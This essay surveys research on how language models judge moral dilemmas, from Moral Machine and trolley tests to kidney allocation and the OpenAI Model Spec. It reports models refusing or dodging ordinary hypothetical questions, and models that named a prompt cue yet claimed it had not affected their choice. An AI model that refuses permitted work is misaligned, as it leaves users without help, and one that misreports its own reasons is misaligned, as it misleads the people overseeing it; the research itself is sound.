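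### The Moral Machine test

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested 75 model configurations from families including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. Nearly all were released in 2024 or 2025. Standard models judged 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, judged 5,000 each because they take longer.

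The answers gave each model nine AMCEs, one for each attribute in the original survey. Takemoto then measured the model's distance from the human results:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²),

where each m is one of the model's AMCEs and each h is the human value. Larger models were closer to people. Multiplying a model's size by ten reduced the distance by about 21%, and size accounted for half of the variation between models. The table shows what the fitted equations imply. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

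| Parameters | Average distance | Reduction in distance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.71 | none |

Even the largest models were some way from the human averages. A model that was off by about 0.24 on every attribute would have a distance of 0.71. After Takemoto controlled for size, newer models were no closer to the human averages than older ones, though the release dates covered too short a period to rule out gradual change. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are third-party estimates.

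The distance also does not show the direction of a disagreement. The human AMCE for age is 0.49, so models with AMCEs of 0.19 and 0.79 are equally far from it, although the first nearly ignores age and the second almost always spares the young. A model that ignored age entirely, as German law requires of a car, would have a distance of at least 0.49 however well it matched people on everything else.

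### Trolley problems and moral instructions

Reasoning looked less helpful in a test with stranger dilemmas. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem from a public collection with more than 100 million votes. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The model that agreed most often with the majority of voters did so 59% of the time. Switching on reasoning made Qwen and Gemini pull the lever 7 percentage points more often but did not bring Qwen closer to the voters.

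Only 38% of voters would sacrifice themselves to save five people, while every model chose to. This is a poor test of agreement because a model has no life to lose. A difference that is harder to dismiss is that 82% of voters would divert a trolley from a good citizen towards a criminal, but most of the models would not.

Ding and colleagues also told the models which moral outlook to adopt. Without such an instruction, the models pulled the lever in 66% of cases. They did so in 82% of cases when told to be utilitarian, 37% when told to obey the law, and 31% when told to be loyal to family. A company that builds a product on a model can therefore change the model's decision rule by adding a sentence that users may never see.

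Telling a model which moral theory to follow does not always work. When the models had to follow deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results, 14% of their answers contradicted their explanations. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that the older GPT-4 was outright utilitarian and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. GPT-3.5 was more responsive to the instruction but often refused to decide.

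Ding and colleagues describe OpenAI's models as favouring intervention and Google's and Alibaba's as more conservative. But each model answered each combination of dilemma and instruction only once, so the results are weak evidence of moral differences between the companies' models.

### Small changes in wording

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models would become more utilitarian in general. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 with several wordings on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini. GPT-4o said yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time and mostly refused or avoided answering, but it said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The other three models nearly always said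 yes to both questions, so most of the apparent difference in ethics came from GPT-4o's refusals.

Wording also mattered in the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. o3-mini endorsed pushing him in 2% of answers when the prompt only named the problem, and in 71% when it described the scene. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing him. Himmelreich also asked the same version of GPT-4o the original trolley question on two occasions, nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%.

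Users are likely to add opinions and feelings to the question. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. Adding one sentence, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, shifted the choices by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with about one point when the same question was repeated without it.

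Cues sometimes shifted a model's choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. In one example, DeepSeek usually saved six old people over five young ones, but a cue in favour of the old made it save the young in six of eight trials. Across the triage questions, about 18% of the statistically significant effects backfired like this. The researchers questioned the models after some of the backfired trials, including trials from a second set of questions about social bias. In 78% of these, the model identified the cue but said it had not affected its choice. A model's own account of its reasons is therefore weak evidence of the rule it follows.

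Reasoning made the models less sensitive to users' appeals but more sensitive to examples. If the prompt contained three earlier cases in which someone had saved the smaller group, reasoning models were especially likely to save the smaller group too. That could matter in a hospital, where staff might paste past decisions into a prompt as a guide.

The language in which a dilemma is posed also affects models' answers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' agreement with people on trolley problems varied systematically by language. It also notes that bilingual people often give more utilitarian answers in their second language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found differences between languages in models' moral judgements that translation errors could not explain. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026),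 ratings in nine languages diverged most when a story implied the state of a country's institutions without stating it. The last two studies covered moral judgements more broadly, not crashes or organ allocation, but a hospital that serves patients in several languages would have reason to test for similar differences.

### Models and kidneys

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models the kidney comparisons that people had answered in earlier surveys. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All of them agreed with people about the two best and two worst of the eight patient profiles.

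People and models disagreed about how to rank the patients in the middle. People on the whole gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse and ranked a 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank frequently. Only Gemini models matched the human order completely. Some models chose by a single feature, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People did not always favor the younger patient. The survey weights given earlier imply that about 66% would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old frequent drinker with cancer in remission.

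These priorities changed with the chat setup. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, as a human participant remembers earlier questions, but put age first when each comparison came in a new conversation. The setup could therefore have affected which patient got the kidney.

In harder comparisons with more features, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to work hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time. For many models, no other feature could outweigh a record of serious crimes. In the trolley test, by contrast, most models would not kill a criminal to save a good citizen. The tests used different models, so the reason for this difference is uncertain. Models may give less weight to withholding a kidney than to steering a trolley at someone, which would fit the distinction between doing and allowing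 harm.

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the rate for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. Unlike people, the models hardly ever chose a coin flip, and rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 choices by 132 people. Qwen-3-14B performed best. Its accuracy in predicting new choices by the same people rose from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases using yes-or-no questions about the patients, reached 78% without the coin-flip option and 64% with it. An organisation that wants to copy people's choices therefore gains little from using a language model instead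 of a tree, which is easier to inspect.

Fine-tuning led the models to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as the person. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped one.

### When the question is about blame

A newer study by three of the same researchers seems to contradict the finding about coin flips. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without reasoning. Each model read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B, unlike Patient A, had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly.

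People and the models gave B nearly the same responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to A, while the models usually answered that chance should decide and that it would be unfair to base the decision on B's behaviour. Reasoning brought most models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but if anything it made the models more likely to choose a lottery.

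The two results are compatible if the models respond to how the question presents the choice. The 2025 test presented age, drinks and dependants as a list. The 2026 test told a story in which A received the kidney because of B's "negative attribute" and asked whether that was fair, which may have made blame the obvious issue. The newer study also used a different set of models, so the format may not fully explain the difference in results.

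Harris, who objects to machines that punish people, would presumably prefer the models' answer to the human one. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) also found that models leaned towards equality, prioritising equal distribution of resources over benefit to patients. In Himmelreich's trolley test, however, the models nearly always favoured saving the greater number. Models seem to have learned different habits for different kinds of question rather than one moral theory.

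None of these studies describes a hospital or transplant service that lets a language model choose between patients. But Hosseini and colleagues report that models already help with clinical notes, diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* notes that people increasingly consult them before seeing a doctor. A model could influence an allocation without making the decision, for example by describing one patient as less likely to look after a new organ.

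### Training a model to hold a stated preference

If the implicit rule is unsuitable, developers might replace it with an explicit one. Lu and colleagues made two versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player social dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to maximise

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same,

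with κ set at 0.5. The second term is a simple version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act the same way. In the earlier table of two car owners, a protective setting saves its owner one unit of risk whatever the other owner does, but costs each owner one unit if both choose it. At κ = 0.5 these effects cancel out, and at any higher value the agent would choose the harm-minimising setting.

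Lu and colleagues then asked both versions, and the original GPT-4o, questions from the 2015 car surveys. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers added a message saying the scenarios were hypothetical research. After that, all three models said in every session that the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Their answers about buying a car differed more. The table shows average likelihoods out of 100. The human figures for the harm-minimising car are estimates from a chart.

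| Car and companion | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising, with a relative | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Harm-minimising, with a co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protective, with a relative | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protective, with a co-worker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

The Kantian version treated relatives and co-workers almost alike, as it was trained to do. The self-interested version is less convincing because it gave the protective car, which a selfish buyer should want, a score of zero when a relative was aboard. Its average score of 20 for the other car is also misleading, because the spread of its answers is consistent with a score of 100 in about a fifth of sessions and zero in the rest. Training on a simple game clearly changed the model's answers about cars, but it did not always produce the preference the researchers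 had specified.

### What agreement with the average shows

A model that matches the Moral Machine's averages has reproduced people's answers to one set of forced choices. Those averages don't show what people would want if they could ask for equal treatment, let alone what a car should do. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the results. Takemoto argues that the models are unlikely to have been trained on the exact scenarios, but people's preference for sparing children is widely known, and a model could repeat it without weighing the options.

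Averages can also create a ranking that the model does not have. In this invented example, a researcher uses two sets of stories to ask a model to compare three moral wrongs, A, B and C, in pairs. The figures are the probabilities that the model judges the first wrong in each pair to be worse.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Implied order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | None (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) |
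| Second set | 90% | 40% | 90% | A, C, B |
| Average | 90% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

Averaging sets of answers can produce a consistent ranking that appears in none of them. Wasson and colleagues found this pattern when they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 without reasoning on 12 sets of comparisons between wrongs such as cruelty, disloyalty and unfairness. For four of the five models, the averaged answers formed a consistent ranking, with physical harm to people as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious, as most people also rank them.

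The separate sets looked much less orderly. Only 36 of the 60 fitted any single ranking, and only eight did so with at least 90% probability on every comparison. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases. The models answered without reasoning, and reasoning might have made them more consistent. Still, a patient or pedestrian would face one decision, not the average of 12, so a test of a model's suitability should report how often its answer changes when nothing morally relevant has changed.

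### Should a model choose, refuse or explain?

OpenAI publishes its principles in a document called the Model Spec. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) reserved firm rules for high-stakes dangers and legality. It said rules were not the right tool for many other conflicts, such as how to approach controversial topics, and for these it set default behaviours that developers and users could override. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which developers' instructions take precedence over users'.

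OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's models do not decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

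These principles give a model little help in choosing between two patients. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, complained that many of the document's examples are easy cases with obvious answers, when readers need hard ones that show where the line is. Deferring to users also does not remove the company's influence, because a user who asks an open question about a trolley problem has given no instruction to follow, so the answer comes from the model's training.

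Himmelreich worries more about default answers than about a utilitarian trend. A default does not respond to the details of a case, and it reaches a huge number of people who may simply accept it. Refusing to answer avoids this problem but leaves a member of a hospital ethics committee without help. GPT-4o's refusals largely disappeared when the wording changed, so they were hardly principled.

For someone thinking through a dilemma, the best response is usually to lay out the considerations and give a view with reasons if the person wants one. The order and emphasis of the points can also steer people. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several defensible answers and how often people choose each. For the earlier choice between a 30-year-old frequent drinker and a 70-year-old rare drinker, a model could report that survey participants would split about 60 to 40, and describe the participants.

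An organisation that has to allocate a real resource needs a decision, but it should not let a model supply the missing weights. It can choose a rule openly, as the designers of the lung score did, and have ordinary software apply it. If the rule calls for a lottery, the organisation should use a random number generator, because language models failed to choose at random in several studies that Dickerson and colleagues cite.
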